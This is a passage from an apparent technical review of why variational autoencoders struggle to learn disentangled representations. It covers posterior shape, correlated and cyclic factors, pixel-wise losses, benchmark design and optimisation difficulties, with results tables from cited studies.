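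Yacoby and colleagues tested this on points along a figure-of-eight curve, generated from a single latent variable. Near the crossing, values in the middle of the latent range and values at both ends produce almost the same point, so the posterior has several peaks. The VAE learned a curve that bent away from the crossing. By one measure, its distance from the true distribution was 0.066, compared with 0.036 for an importance-weighted autoencoder (IWAE). The IWAE's objective uses several encoder samples at once, which makes it act like a VAE with a more flexible posterior. Half of the training runs started from the true parameters, so poor starting points are unlikely to explain the VAE's error.

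The VAE fitted the data well on a plain circle, where few points had an ambiguous posterior. On the figure of eight, it got a better ELBO with two latent variables than with one, even though a single variable had generated the data. With two, the average information in each latent variable fell by about a quarter. A VAE with spare latent variables can therefore avoid a misfit by spreading one factor over several of them.

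Yacoby and colleagues recommend a more flexible posterior for data like these when the latent space must be very small. But replacing the diagonal posterior with a more flexible one lowered disentanglement scores on dSprites and Shapes3D.

### Discrete factors

Some factors, such as the class of a handwritten digit or the shape in dSprites, have no intermediate values. A VAE with Gaussian latent variables and a continuous decoder generates a connected family of images, so it must generate images between a square and a heart. To make such images rare, the decoder's output has to change very quickly over a small part of the latent space.

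Yacoby and colleagues imitated this situation by using a decoder shaped like a smooth staircase to generate points clustered around a circle. The VAE learned less steep steps and so misrepresented the clusters. Its learned distribution was 0.361 from the true one, compared with 0.057 for the IWAE, a much larger gap than on the figure of eight. They suggest that popular image datasets, in which similar images form clusters, could cause the same problem, but they tested only artificial data with a one-dimensional latent space.

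### Dependent factors

People with long feet tend to be tall. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to show why dependence between factors is a problem for a VAE. If foot length and height each had a latent variable, the model would sample them independently from its prior and generate too many tall people with short feet.

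They prove that when the factors are dependent and the prior is independent, only an entangled model can reach the best possible likelihood. The proof assumes that a misfit in the factors produces an equal misfit in the images, which is correct if each image reveals its factor values. By contrast, disentangled and entangled models fit equally well in the impossibility theorem of Locatello and colleagues.

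A disentangled model's disadvantage grows with the correlation between the factors. For two Gaussian factors with a correlation of 0.9, its log-likelihood falls short of the best possible by −½ ln(1 − 0.81), or 0.83 nats per image. With a correlation of 0.5, the shortfall is only 0.14 nats. A model with one latent variable for the sum of the standardised factors and another for their difference has no shortfall. If the two factors change the image equally and in orthogonal directions, the columns for the sum and difference are also orthogonal, so a diagonal posterior doesn't discourage this solution.

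To test the effect, Träuble and colleagues correlated two factors in each of five versions of dSprites, Shapes3D and MPI3D, and left the other factors independent. They drew the two factors' values, c₁ and c₂, with probability proportional to exp(−(c₁ − αc₂)²/2σ²), where α puts the factors on the same scale and a smaller σ means a stronger correlation. For each dataset and correlation strength, they trained the six VAE methods from the 2019 study at six regularisation strengths with five seeds. This gave 180 models per combination and 2,880 in all. They trained another 1,380 models with weak supervision.

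The entanglement score measures how strongly two factors share latent variables, based on which latent variables a classifier uses to predict each factor. The table gives averages over 180 models.

| Correlated pair | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | Uncorrelated | Median of other pairs, σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D, size and orientation | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Shapes3D, object colour and size | 0.29 | 0.28 | – | – | 0.07 |
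| Shapes3D, object colour and orientation | 0.25 | 0.23 | – | – | 0.10 |
| dSprites, orientation and horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| MPI3D, two arm positions | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

On Shapes3D, a strong correlation raised the score almost fivefold, while a weak one had little effect. The score changed much less on dSprites and MPI3D. A version of the score based on mutual information rose more sharply on dSprites, from 0.14 to 0.34, but on MPI3D only from 0.49 to 0.54. The models already entangled the MPI3D factors when those factors were independent in the data, so dependence between factors cannot explain the poor results on that dataset. Dependence could still matter a great deal for everyday photographs, where strong correlations are common.

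In models trained on Shapes3D images where object size and orientation were strongly correlated, one latent variable typically made the object bigger as it turned, and another covered deviations from that trend. The models had still learned how size and orientation act separately. One model could reconstruct large objects at angles that never occurred with that size in training, and its codes for these images continued the pattern of the training codes.

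Träuble and colleagues needed only 100 labelled images to correct the axes. They fitted a linear regression from the two entangled latent variables to the true factors, which lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.17. Linear regression can fail when a factor, such as colour, has no natural order. Training on pairs of images that differed in one factor also worked well, often giving a perfect DCI score even when the factors were correlated.

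Standard disentanglement scores did not reveal the problem because they average over all the factors. A model can therefore score well while badly entangling the two factors a user most wants to separate.

Later work has mostly tried to drop the assumption of independence. *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (2022) argues that VAE methods wrongly equate disentangled latent variables with statistically independent ones. The alternative in its title, factorised support, requires only that every combination of factor values be possible. Simon and colleagues' result for dependent factors has the same requirement.

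Matthes, Han and Shen (2025), in *Mechanistic Independence*, define factors by how they act on the data, so correlations between factors do not affect the definition. Foot length and height could then count as separate factors however closely they are correlated. *Towards Unsupervised Causal Representation Learning via Latent Additive Noise Model Causal Autoencoders* (2025) instead assumes that some factors cause others and restricts how they may do so. It describes recovering causally related factors without any supervision as an open problem.

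### Rotation and other cyclic factors

Rotating an object by 360 degrees returns it to where it started, so its possible angles form a circle, while the values of a single latent variable lie on a line. *Topological Obstructions to Autoencoding* (2021) explains that if one such variable represents the angle, images at 1 degree and 359 degrees, which look almost the same, have codes at opposite ends of its range. No continuous encoder can map the full circle to a line without giving two different angles the same code.

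A second latent variable removes this obstacle, as it does for hue, and the early β-VAE on dSprites used two latent variables for rotation. But de Haan (2018), in *Topological Constraints on Homeomorphic Auto-Encoding*, points out that the larger latent space then contains regions with few codes. If the codes form a circle around the origin, one such region is the centre of the circle, where a standard Gaussian prior has its highest density. The VAE would have to distort the circle or generate images from codes it had rarely seen in training.

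Even a VAE with a circular latent space can fail to represent rotation continuously. *Topological Obstructions and How to Avoid Them* (2023) trained such VAEs on images of a rotating L-shaped block. Some encoders first arranged the images along a figure of eight, which produced jumps when the network projected this shape onto the circle. This was a failure of optimisation, since a continuous solution existed.

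*Addressing the Topological Defects of Disentanglement via Distributed Operators* (Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Deny, 2021) studied the harder task of separating rotation from shape. Its experiments rotated MNIST digits to ten evenly spaced angles and trained a VAE, a β-VAE and a CCI-VAE, a variant that gradually lets the codes carry more information. When every image was a 4, all three models mostly succeeded, in that changing one latent variable turned the digit through a range of angles.

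All three failed when the data included all ten digits. Even in the best traversals, the digit's shape changed along with its rotation. When Bouchacourt and colleagues rotated test images, the codes varied across many latent variables, and PCA showed that this variation was not confined to a few directions. By contrast, in the Shapes3D model that Träuble and colleagues examined, the two entangled factors shared just two latent variables.

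The successes were judged by eye from the best traversals. The models were selected for the lowest validation loss, which is a poor guide to disentanglement, so other runs may have disentangled the data better. The experiment also changed several things at once, because all ten digits together vary in shape far more than 4s alone.

Bad luck is a less likely explanation because a similar failure occurred with supervision. Bouchacourt and colleagues gave an ordinary autoencoder pairs of images and the angle between them. The model rotated the first two latent variables by that angle, left the others unchanged and decoded the result. This worked for some digits and failed for others. On 2,000 random shapes made by joining five points, the model often replaced the shape with a different, stereotypical one. Results were similar when the images were shifted instead of rotated. The researchers acknowledge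 that a larger model with more data might do better.

They also prove, without relying on mapping a circle onto a line, that perfect separation is impossible for a continuous encoder that has to handle every possible image. For example, an image might have three pixels in a row, and a shift might move the last pixel round to the front. Most of these images have three shifted versions, so a disentangled code needs one part with three possible values for the shift and another part for everything else. But shifting an all-black image changes nothing, so no single shift value is correct for it.

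The general proof uses the fact that the space of all images is connected, meaning that any image can change gradually into any other. For a finite set of rotations or shifts, the part of the code that records the transformation can take only a few separate values. A continuous encoder cannot jump between these values, so it must assign the same one to every image and therefore cannot record the transformation.

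The problem also affects images that are nearly symmetric. If an equilateral triangle has a tiny mark on one corner, a 120-degree turn produces almost the same image, but the code for its angle must change substantially. Digits can be ambiguous too. A 0 looks much the same after half a turn, and an upside-down 6 can also be described as an upright 9. A 4 has no such ambiguity, which may help explain why the first experiment succeeded.

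The theorem does not show how much symmetry contributed to the failures. A real dataset contains only a small fraction of all possible images, and an encoder can behave badly on the rest without harming its results. Random five-point shapes are also rarely symmetric, yet the supervised model failed on many of them.

Bouchacourt and colleagues propose dropping the requirement that each factor have its own latent variables. Instead, each transformation has an operator that may change the whole latent code. Their "shift operator" divides the code into blocks and cyclically shifts the entries of each block by the same number of places. A linear autoencoder with this operator learned rotations, translations and combinations of the two. However, they trained it on pairs of transformed images, it used about as many latent variables as pixels, and its individual latent variables were no longer interpretable.

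### Scenes with many objects

Photographs of streets vary in far more ways than a typical VAE has latent variables. A decoder with ten latent variables can generate at most a ten-dimensional family of images. If lighting, weather, traffic and buildings vary in 50 independent ways, the model cannot have one latent variable per factor, however well it is trained. It must treat most of this variation as noise or use some latent variables to represent several factors at once.

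Interchangeable objects violate the assumption of a Gaussian posterior even when there are enough latent variables. Suppose an image shows two identical white balls, and the decoder has a pair of latent variables for the position of each. Swapping the values of the two pairs produces the same image, so the true posterior has two equally high peaks. If the peaks are well separated, a Gaussian that covers only one of them leaves the ELBO ln 2, or 0.69 nats, below the log-likelihood. Five identical balls have 120 orderings, and the gap grows to ln 120, or 4.8 nats.

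The encoder cannot avoid the ambiguity by using a consistent rule to name the balls. If the balls circle each other for half a turn, they exchange places and the image is the same as at the start. Names that followed the balls would now be swapped, but the encoder must give the same image the same names, so any rule must switch the names abruptly at some point during the turn. Bouchacourt and colleagues leave transformations of separate objects within one image to future work.

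Occlusion makes the effect of one factor depend on another. When a ball rolls completely behind a box, its position no longer affects the image, so the encoder cannot infer it. While the ball is partly visible, moving it changes more or fewer pixels depending on where the box is. The decoder Jacobian's column for the ball's position then depends on the box's position, which violates Allen's condition on column lengths. Rotating a solid object in three dimensions has a similar effect because it hides parts of the object's surface. Matthes and colleagues' identifiability results allow different factor values to produce the same image, but they recover groups of latent variables, not necessarily individual ones.

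### Whether independent axes are the right target

*Disentangling Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (Mathieu, Rainforth and colleagues, 2019) argues that independent latent variables are the wrong goal for most complex data. The true factors may depend on one another or greatly outnumber the latent variables, and many real datasets may have no well-defined list of factors. Even if such a list exists, a finite set of images may not contain enough information to recover it.

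"Disentangling Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders" proposes a broader goal called decomposition, which has two requirements. First, the codes of different images must overlap by a suitable amount. With too little overlap, the code becomes a lookup table in which similar images can have unrelated codes, and with too much, it contains little information about any image. Second, the codes for the whole dataset, taken together, must match a prior that expresses the structure the researcher wants, such as clusters, a hierarchy or sparsity (only a few latent variables are active for each image). Disentanglement is the special case in which that structure is independence between the latent variables.

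A prior with ten clusters could suit MNIST's digit classes better than a single Gaussian. For portraits, a prior that allowed correlations could let the model represent beards and short hair separately without generating every combination equally often. Such a prior would remove the likelihood penalty that Träuble and colleagues identified, but it would not by itself make the latent axes match the two factors.

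Träuble and colleagues argue for separating correlated factors anyway, because a user may want to change someone's height without changing their foot size, or apply the model to a population in which the correlation is weaker. Mathieu and colleagues' argument is stronger against requiring statistical independence than against wanting to control each factor separately. They accept that choosing a prior is subjective and depends on the intended use, so the researcher has to supply some of the structure that unsupervised disentanglement was supposed to discover.

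## Were the simple benchmarks easy by accident?

The researchers who built the standard benchmarks may have unintentionally supplied some of this structure. A VAE's reconstruction term usually compares images pixel by pixel, and the listed factors in dSprites and Shapes3D change the pixels in ways that suit this comparison. One group tested this explanation by building a dataset without this match, and another by slightly altering dSprites and Shapes3D. VAEs disentangled these datasets much less well, although a person could name the factors just as easily.

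### What a pixel-by-pixel loss measures

Suppose a black image contains a white 10×10-pixel square, with black pixels equal to 0 and white pixels equal to 1. If the square moves k pixels to the right, where k is at most 10, then 10k pixels turn black and another 10k turn white, so the squared distance between the two images is 20k. After 10 pixels the old and new squares no longer overlap, and the squared distance stays at 200 however much further the square moves.

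These distances affect the latent space because the encoder adds noise to its codes. As *Data Overlap* (Michlo, James and Klein, 2022) describes, when the encoder's distributions for two images overlap, the decoder sometimes receives a code that could have come from either, and it may reconstruct the wrong image. This mistake adds roughly the squared distance between the two images to the loss. Confusing two squares that are one pixel apart adds 20, while confusing two distant squares adds 200. Training can therefore reduce the loss by giving neighbouring codes to images with similar pixels, which puts the squares' codes in order of position.

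On this account, the KL term matters because it keeps the noise large enough to cause such mistakes. Michlo and colleagues trace the idea to *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018), which still described it as unknown why the latent axes of a β-VAE match the factors people choose.

The distance is 200 whether a square has moved 15 pixels or 40. This isn't a problem if the dataset includes the positions in between, because a chain of close neighbours then connects the two ends. The need for these intermediate positions helps explain why the early β-VAE did worse on dSprites when Higgins and colleagues removed intermediate factor values.

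### Distances in the standard datasets

Michlo and colleagues compared pairs of images that differ in only one factor. In dSprites and Shapes3D, images with closer factor values generally had more similar pixels. They then trained a β-VAE on Cars3D and found that the distances between its codes followed the pixel distances between the images. But pixel distances in Cars3D did not always follow differences in viewing angle, and models often used one latent variable to rotate the car part of the way and another to flip it.

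The next table gives the average squared difference per pixel when only the named factor changes.

| Dataset | Factors, from largest to smallest effect |
|---|---|
| dSprites | Vertical position 0.058, horizontal position 0.056, scale 0.025, shape 0.021, orientation 0.017 |
| Shapes3D | Wall colour 0.112, floor colour 0.109, object colour 0.042, shape 0.021, scale 0.018, orientation 0.012 |
| Cars3D | Horizontal viewing angle 0.036, car model 0.035, elevation 0.017 |
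| SmallNORB | Lighting 0.053, category 0.011, rotation 0.009, individual toy 0.007, elevation 0.003 |

A VAE should learn the factors with the largest effects first, because encoding them removes the most reconstruction error. The VAEs in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* learned the dSprites factors in the same order as the table as their codes were allowed to carry more information. The table's order also fits the dSprites findings that β-VAEs recover orientation worst and that the selection rule of Estermann and colleagues favoured models that had learned only the factors with the largest effects.

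In SmallNORB, lighting accounts for most of the pixel difference between two random images, which may contribute to the very low MIG scores there. But unequal effects on pixels cannot be the whole explanation, because VAEs score fairly well on Shapes3D, where wall colour changes the pixels almost ten times as much as orientation does.

### A dataset with constant distances

Michlo and colleagues built a dataset called XYSquares, in which each 64-by-64-pixel image contains a red, a green and a blue square, each 8 pixels wide. Each square has two factors, its horizontal and vertical position, and each factor can take eight values, which gives 262,144 images in total. Because the positions don't overlap, changing any one factor always produces the same pixel distance, whether the square moves to the next position or to the far side of the image.

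Michlo and colleagues trained β-VAEs on XYSquares and on four standard datasets, with eight values of β and either 9 or 25 latent variables. They also trained Ada-GVAE, a weakly supervised VAE that learns from pairs of images known to share some factor values. Both methods had far lower MIG and DCI scores on XYSquares than on the other datasets, even in their best runs. The researchers published these scores only as graphs. In the latent traversals, changing one latent variable had no clear effect that matched a factor.

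They then moved the grid positions closer together, from 8 pixels apart to 1, while keeping the number of images the same. Disentanglement improved as the spacing shrank. The reason is visible in the distances for a single square:

- At a spacing of 8 pixels, every move has a squared distance of 128.
- At 7 pixels, a move to a neighbouring position has a distance of 112, and every longer move along the row has a distance of 128.
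- At 1 pixel, the distance rises by 16 with every step, from 16 to 112.

With a spacing of 7 pixels, the distances are already enough to order the positions, but the difference between 112 and 128 is small. Michlo and colleagues note that such data is still hard for VAEs to disentangle.

Both β-VAE and Ada-GVAE also scored much higher when Michlo and colleagues returned to the original spacing and changed the loss. They added a second reconstruction term, which blurs both the image and its reconstruction before comparing them. The blur averages each pixel with its neighbours in a 63-by-63 block, so even squares on opposite sides of the image overlap after blurring. They multiplied this term by 3,969 because the differences between blurred images are small. The images and factors were the same as before, so the failure on XYSquares came from the combination of the data and the pixel-by-pixel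 loss.

The failure is less surprising given that moving the red square diagonally changes exactly as many pixels as moving it sideways. All 64 of its positions are therefore equally far apart, and the pixel distances carry no information about rows and columns. A person recognises horizontal and vertical position because they know which pixels are next to each other, but a pixel-by-pixel loss does not use this information. The networks' convolutional layers do, and Michlo and colleagues suspect that this kind of network bias explains why a few images had closer codes than the loss alone would predict.

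### Altering a benchmark without changing its factors

Pixel distances can explain why codes are ordered, but not why each latent variable follows a single factor. Rotating the latent space does not change the distances between codes, as Michlo and colleagues acknowledge. Their evidence therefore does not fully support their conclusion that researchers have focused too much on regularisation. When other researchers replaced the diagonal posterior with a more flexible one, disentanglement fell on the same data.

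*Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures* (Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius, 2021) tested the choice of axes more directly. It built on the finding that a diagonal posterior aligns the latent axes with the principal directions of the data near each image. If VAEs disentangle the benchmarks only because those directions match the listed factors, a small change to the directions should prevent disentanglement.

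They designed the change automatically:

1. They trained β-VAEs on the original images with different random seeds, and selected the most disentangled and the most entangled model by MIG.
2. They froze both encoders and continued to give them the original images, so that the codes stayed fixed.
3. They trained another network to turn each image's factor values into a faint pattern, which they added to the image. This network learned patterns that made the altered images easier to reconstruct from the entangled codes and harder to reconstruct from the disentangled ones. Both decoders kept training on the altered images throughout.
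4. They altered the whole dataset in this way and trained new models on it.

For Shapes3D, using four models of each kind gave better results. On a scale from 0 to 1, the pattern changed each pixel by at most 0.1 in dSprites and 0.175 in Shapes3D. Every image kept its original factor values.

Such a faint change can matter because squared differences add up across the image. Moving the white square by one pixel gives a squared distance of 20, while changing all 4,096 pixels of a 64-by-64 image by 0.1 gives about 41. The network also had to reduce all the factor values to a single number before drawing the pattern. If that number depends on both position and size, changing either factor changes the pattern, so their columns in the decoder Jacobian share a component and may stop being orthogonal. The diagonal posterior may then favour different axes.

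Zietlow and colleagues trained each model on the original images, the altered images and a control version with random noise of the same maximum strength. They gave every model exactly as many latent variables as the dataset has factors. The table shows the average MIG over ten seeds.

| Model | dSprites, original | dSprites, altered | dSprites, noise | Shapes3D, original | Shapes3D, altered | Shapes3D, noise |
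|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| FactorVAE | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| SlowVAE | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| PCL (not a VAE) | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

On Shapes3D, the MIG of all four VAE methods fell by more than half, while random noise did not lower it. The β-VAE's MIG dropped from 0.60 to 0.09, close to the 0.06 of an ordinary autoencoder, which has no preferred axes. DCI also fell for all four methods, though less sharply, from 0.73 to 0.43 for the β-VAE.

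The evidence from dSprites is weaker. Noise alone accounted for more than half of the β-VAE's drop and hurt FactorVAE more than the designed pattern did. Zietlow and colleagues explain that dSprites images vary so little that noise can hide the effect of minor factors such as orientation.

Retuning the models did not solve the problem. Much stronger regularisation raised some scores, but only when the models used fewer latent variables than there were factors, so they could no longer represent every factor separately. Zietlow and colleagues excluded those runs.

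Permutation contrastive learning (PCL), the non-variational method in the comparison, learns from sequences of images by distinguishing real successive images from shuffled ones. It has no decoder, reconstruction loss or diagonal posterior, so it doesn't depend on the local directions that the pattern changed. The larger differences between images remained, and PCL scored about as well as before. Learning from sequences doesn't explain this by itself, because SlowVAE also uses information about changes over time, and its MIG on Shapes3D fell from 0.53 to 0.13. PCL's success shows that the altered images still contained enough information to separate the factors, but it doesn't show that a method could do so using only unordered images.

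On the original Shapes3D images, the entangled models repeatedly encoded wall colour and object orientation in the same pair of latent variables, with colour as the angle around the centre and orientation as the distance from it. The unaltered data therefore already allowed an alternative to the disentangled encoding, and the pattern made models more likely to learn it.

### Fine texture and photographs

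Texture can remove the distance signal even when an object moves in small steps. An example is a square whose pixels are randomly black or white, instead of all white, on a uniform grey background with a value of 0.5. The texture moves with the square.

If the textured square moves k pixels, where k is at most 10, its old and new positions share 100 − 10k pixels. Each of these now shows a different part of the random texture, so its average squared change is 0.5. Another 20k pixels change between grey and either black or white, a squared change of 0.25 each. The average total is 0.5 × (100 − 10k) + 0.25 × 20k = 50. A shift of one pixel therefore produces the same average squared change as a shift of 30. The blurred distances below use the 63-by-63 blur and ignore the edges of the image.

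| Shift in pixels | White square on black | White square, blurred | Textured square on grey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.008 | 50 |
| 5 | 100 | 0.16 | 50 |
| 10 | 200 | 0.51 | 50 |
| 20 | 200 | 1.27 | 50 |
| 30 | 200 | 2.02 | 50 |

Blurring extends the signal for the white square, but it would do little for the textured one, because the blur turns its black and white pixels into nearly the same grey as the background.

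Photographs lie between these extremes. Neighbouring pixels on a smooth wall or a cheek have similar values, so a small movement changes them only slightly. Pixels in gravel, fur or leaves differ sharply over short distances, so a movement of a few pixels can change them as much as a large one. When the texture is coarser, the distance keeps rising over a longer movement. If the random patches were 5 pixels wide instead of 1, it would rise for roughly the first 5 pixels.

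This calculation applies to texture that moves with an object. In Scream-dSprites, the texture stays with a randomly chosen background, which may be one reason the texture did not lower the MIG. Very dense sampling can also help, because even a detailed object changes smoothly if it moves by a small enough fraction of a pixel, but photographs are rarely sampled that densely.

### Coincidence or a reasonable assumption about objects?

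Michlo, Klein and James call disentanglement "largely accidental" in the 2023 version of *Overlooked Implications of the Reconstruction Loss for VAE Disentanglement*. They point out that researchers choose the factors. A researcher could describe a colour by its red, green and blue values, by its hue, saturation and brightness, or by a category. The images and the trained VAE stay the same under each description, but the disentanglement score can change. A high score therefore shows that the researcher's description agrees with the pixel distances, and getting a different set of factors may require changing the loss.

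Simon and colleagues give a reason to think the agreement is more than luck. They define factors by their orthogonal effects on the data, and argue that people distinguish concepts in the same way. In their view, VAEs succeed on synthetic data because its factors are well separated, and fail on more complex data that lacks this structure.

The two positions lead to different readings of Zietlow and colleagues' experiment. If the faint pattern gives position and size a shared effect, the two may no longer count as separate factors under Simon and colleagues' definition, and a VAE that mixes them is responding correctly to the new data. But a person looking at the altered images would still want position and size separated and would probably ignore the pattern, so a definition based on pixels can give a faint effect more importance than a person would.

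Some of the match between factors and pixels reflects how real objects behave. They move through intermediate positions, and a small movement usually leaves most of an image unchanged. XYSquares excludes the intermediate positions, so a VAE's failure on it is weak evidence about data that include them. Position and size also have nearly orthogonal effects on the image for many simple shapes, not just those in dSprites.

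But the benchmarks go further than this general assumption by varying only a few factors, giving most of them large and separate effects on the pixels, and keeping almost everything else constant. In photographs, shadows depend on both an object's shape and the direction of the light, and automatic exposure can change the brightness of the whole image when one bright object gets bigger. As in the pattern that Zietlow and colleagues added, several factors contribute to the same change. Nobody designed these effects to cause entanglement, so they may cause less of it than the pattern did. Zietlow and colleagues leave open whether real-world data reliably have the local structure that VAEs need.

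The assumption about objects is therefore reasonable, but a pixel-by-pixel loss captures it only under favourable conditions. Choices by the benchmarks' designers made those conditions common, even if the designers were not thinking about VAEs' pixel distances.

### Would a perceptual loss help with natural images?

A perceptual loss compares the features that a pretrained network computes from two images, such as edges, textures or parts of objects. A simple feature, each pixel's squared difference from grey, shows why this could help with the textured square. This feature is 0.25 everywhere inside the square and 0 outside, so moving the square k pixels gives a squared distance of 1.25k up to k = 10. The order of positions is recoverable again, and blurring the feature would extend this to longer distances.

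A perceptual loss would also change which axes a VAE favours. How much the encoder's noise increases the reconstruction loss would depend on how each latent variable changes the features, so a diagonal posterior would favour latent variables with orthogonal effects on the features instead of the pixels. Whether this improves disentanglement depends on the features. For instance, a network trained to recognise objects regardless of position might discard some of the information needed to encode position. Michlo and colleagues similarly warn that a loss that helps with one factor may make another harder to learn.

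The clearest recent evidence from natural images concerns colour. Santamaria, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications*, studied the VAEs inside five text-to-image systems, including Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX.2. Developers train such VAEs on natural images with perceptual losses and adversarial losses, which use a second network to penalise unrealistic output. The KL term has a weight of only about one millionth. Each code is a small grid with 4 to 32 numbers, or channels, at every location.

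Colours in natural images vary mainly along three uncorrelated axes: brightness, red–green and blue–yellow. Santamaria and colleagues approximated each encoder with a linear function and found that the patterns the encoder responded to most strongly followed these axes. Adding a constant to a single latent channel across the whole grid also shifted the decoded image's colour in a consistent direction. VAEs trained on complex photographs therefore preserve at least one kind of structure in natural images.

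However, the individual channels were usually not disentangled. A channel typically changed a mixture of colours, and several channels could have similar effects. Small changes to a channel altered only colour, but larger ones also altered edges and textures. The researchers had to measure how each channel affected colour and then apply a method similar to PCA to find separate colour directions. When a small trained network chose how far to move along these directions, FLUX's accuracy at producing exact colours from one standard list rose from 5.86 to 81.20 per cent.

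Models with only three channels came much closer to disentanglement, with one channel for brightness and two for the opposing colour pairs. This is consistent with the explanation based on the diagonal posterior, but an ordinary three-channel autoencoder aligned with the same axes, even though its objective has no preferred axes. Something else in the data, the networks or the training must therefore favour them too. The study does not isolate the effect of the perceptual loss. Colour is an unusually easy case, because a change of colour can affect all the pixels similarly without moving any edges, so the result is little evidence about pose or position.

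*Disentangled representations of microscopy images* (2025) applies the same idea to the input of the VAE. It replaces RGB pixels with features from DINO, a network trained on a large set of unlabelled photographs. Because a VAE reconstructs its input, distances between features replace distances between pixels. After choosing DINO from several pretrained networks, the researchers trained Ada-GVAE on images with known factors, including a version of dSprites with varied textures and colours. They then continued training on unlabelled microscope images with a β-VAE. But the first stage used pairs of images that differed in a fixed number of known factors, so the method does not test whether better features are enough for disentanglement without supervision.

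## Is the failure caused by optimisation?

A VAE can also fail to disentangle data that suit its assumptions and its loss. The ELBO is not a concave function of the networks' weights, so training can stop at a local optimum even though a better solution exists. This explains an entangled result only if a disentangled solution has a higher ELBO and training missed it. If the entangled solution has the higher ELBO, the cause is the objective, and better optimisation would only find that solution more reliably. If both have the same ELBO, which one training finds depends on the random seed.

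The comparison only makes sense between models with the same β and the same treatment of noise, because changing either changes the objective itself.

### The linear baseline

The linear VAE shows what training looks like when bad optima are not a problem. Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*, analysed one with a linear decoder, a linear encoder and a single diagonal covariance for all data points. They proved three results:

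- The highest ELBO equals the highest log-likelihood that probabilistic PCA can reach.
- At that optimum, the decoder's columns are the principal directions of the data, each multiplied by a scale factor, as long as the variances along them differ.
- The ELBO has no local maxima beyond those of the log-likelihood.

The third result holds because a diagonal posterior penalises rotated axes. If the decoder's columns are not orthogonal, a slight rotation towards orthogonality lowers this penalty without changing the likelihood, so such a decoder cannot be a local maximum.

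If researchers fix the decoder's noise variance too high, the decoder that maximises the log-likelihood can ignore some directions of variation in the data. In the earlier example with data variances of 4 and 1, a noise variance of 2 makes the best decoder ignore the direction whose variance is 1. If the model learns the noise variance too, training can lower it and recover that direction. In experiments by Lucas and colleagues on 1,000 MNIST images, linear VAEs with learned noise variance reached ELBOs almost indistinguishable from the theoretical maximum.

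Even a linear VAE can stop short of the optimum, though. Training usually estimates the gradient from random samples of the latent variables. Lucas and colleagues found that training with sampled gradients converged more slowly than training with the exact gradient, and reached an ELBO of 939.3 instead of 950.7.

### Slow alignment

Training may not reach the best optimum in a reasonable time, even when there are no bad optima. Bao, Lucas and colleagues (2020), in *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually*, studied a linear autoencoder that penalises the weights of each latent variable by a different amount. Every local minimum of its loss is a global minimum, at which the latent axes match the principal directions.

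Gradient descent quickly finds the subspace that contains the principal directions, because the wrong subspace gives poor reconstructions. It then rotates the axes within that subspace very slowly, because rotating them barely changes the loss. Bao and colleagues compare the loss to a narrow, nearly circular valley with steep sides and an almost level floor.

The condition number measures this difficulty. It is the ratio of the steepest to the shallowest curvature at the optimum, and gradient descent needs roughly proportionally more steps as it grows. For k latent variables and data variances σ₁² > … > σₖ², Bao and colleagues show that it is at least

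2(k − 1)(σ₁² − σₖ²) · Σᵢ(σᵢ² − σₖ²) / (σ₁²σₖ²), with i running from 2 to k − 1

If the variances are k, k − 1, and so on down to 1, this bound is about 38 for 5 latent variables, 583 for 10 and 6,173 for 20. The bound assumes the best penalties, which in practice nobody knows in advance. On artificial data with 1,000 dimensions, models with large latent spaces did not get close to the right axes within 50,000 passes through the data. Adam, a widely used optimiser, made training faster but did not remove the problem.

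Bao and colleagues then changed the update rule so that each step also rotates the encoder and decoder weights together. This rotation does not change the reconstruction, but it aligned the axes much faster. The slowness therefore came from gradient descent on these losses, not from missing information in the data.

Their bound does not cover VAEs, but a VAE can have the same weakness. When the data variances are nearly equal, misaligned axes barely lower a linear VAE's ELBO, so a researcher monitoring the ELBO could reasonably stop training before the axes have finished rotating. This would be more likely if many factors had similar effects on the image.

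### What nonlinearity changes

Lucas and colleagues point out that their result about local maxima no longer holds in general when the encoder is nonlinear, even if the decoder is linear. They trained linear decoders with several different encoders on MNIST and got final ELBOs between −1098.2 and −1119.6. None of the more complicated encoders beat the linear one, which is the best possible encoder for a linear decoder.

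They also trained deep VAEs on MNIST and CelebA with a learned noise variance, varying only its starting value. The table gives averages over five runs. A latent variable counts as collapsed if its KL term is below 0.01 nats for at least 99 per cent of images.

| Starting noise variance | MNIST, final ELBO | MNIST, collapsed | CelebA, final ELBO | CelebA, collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −1022.2 | 74% | −51,109.5 | 53% |
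| 1 | −1011.1 | 48% | −50,631.2 | 55% |
| 0.1 | −1025.4 | 29% | −50,646.9 | 29% |
| 0.01 | −1030.6 | 23% | −51,285.0 | 6% |
| 0.001 | −1038.7 | 27% | −51,695.1 | 0% |

The models for each dataset had the same objective, so training missed a better solution for those with lower ELBOs. This is clear evidence that optimisation fails in deep VAEs, on digits as well as faces. Lucas and colleagues measured collapse rather than disentanglement, so their results don't show that the missed solutions were more disentangled.

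*The Usual Suspects?* (Dai, Wang and Wipf, 2019) proved that very little nonlinearity is enough to create a bad optimum. The decoder it studies is linear except for a final step that moves every output slightly towards zero and sets the smallest to exactly zero. However slight this step is, some datasets give the VAE two optima. The global one reconstructs the data perfectly, while at the other every latent variable has collapsed. The bad optimum remains even if training can adjust the noise variance.

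The proof uses datasets built for the purpose, so Dai and colleagues also give an argument about ordinary deep networks:

1. A deep autoencoder can get stuck at a high reconstruction error even without a KL term. In their experiments, the error got worse as the networks got deeper.
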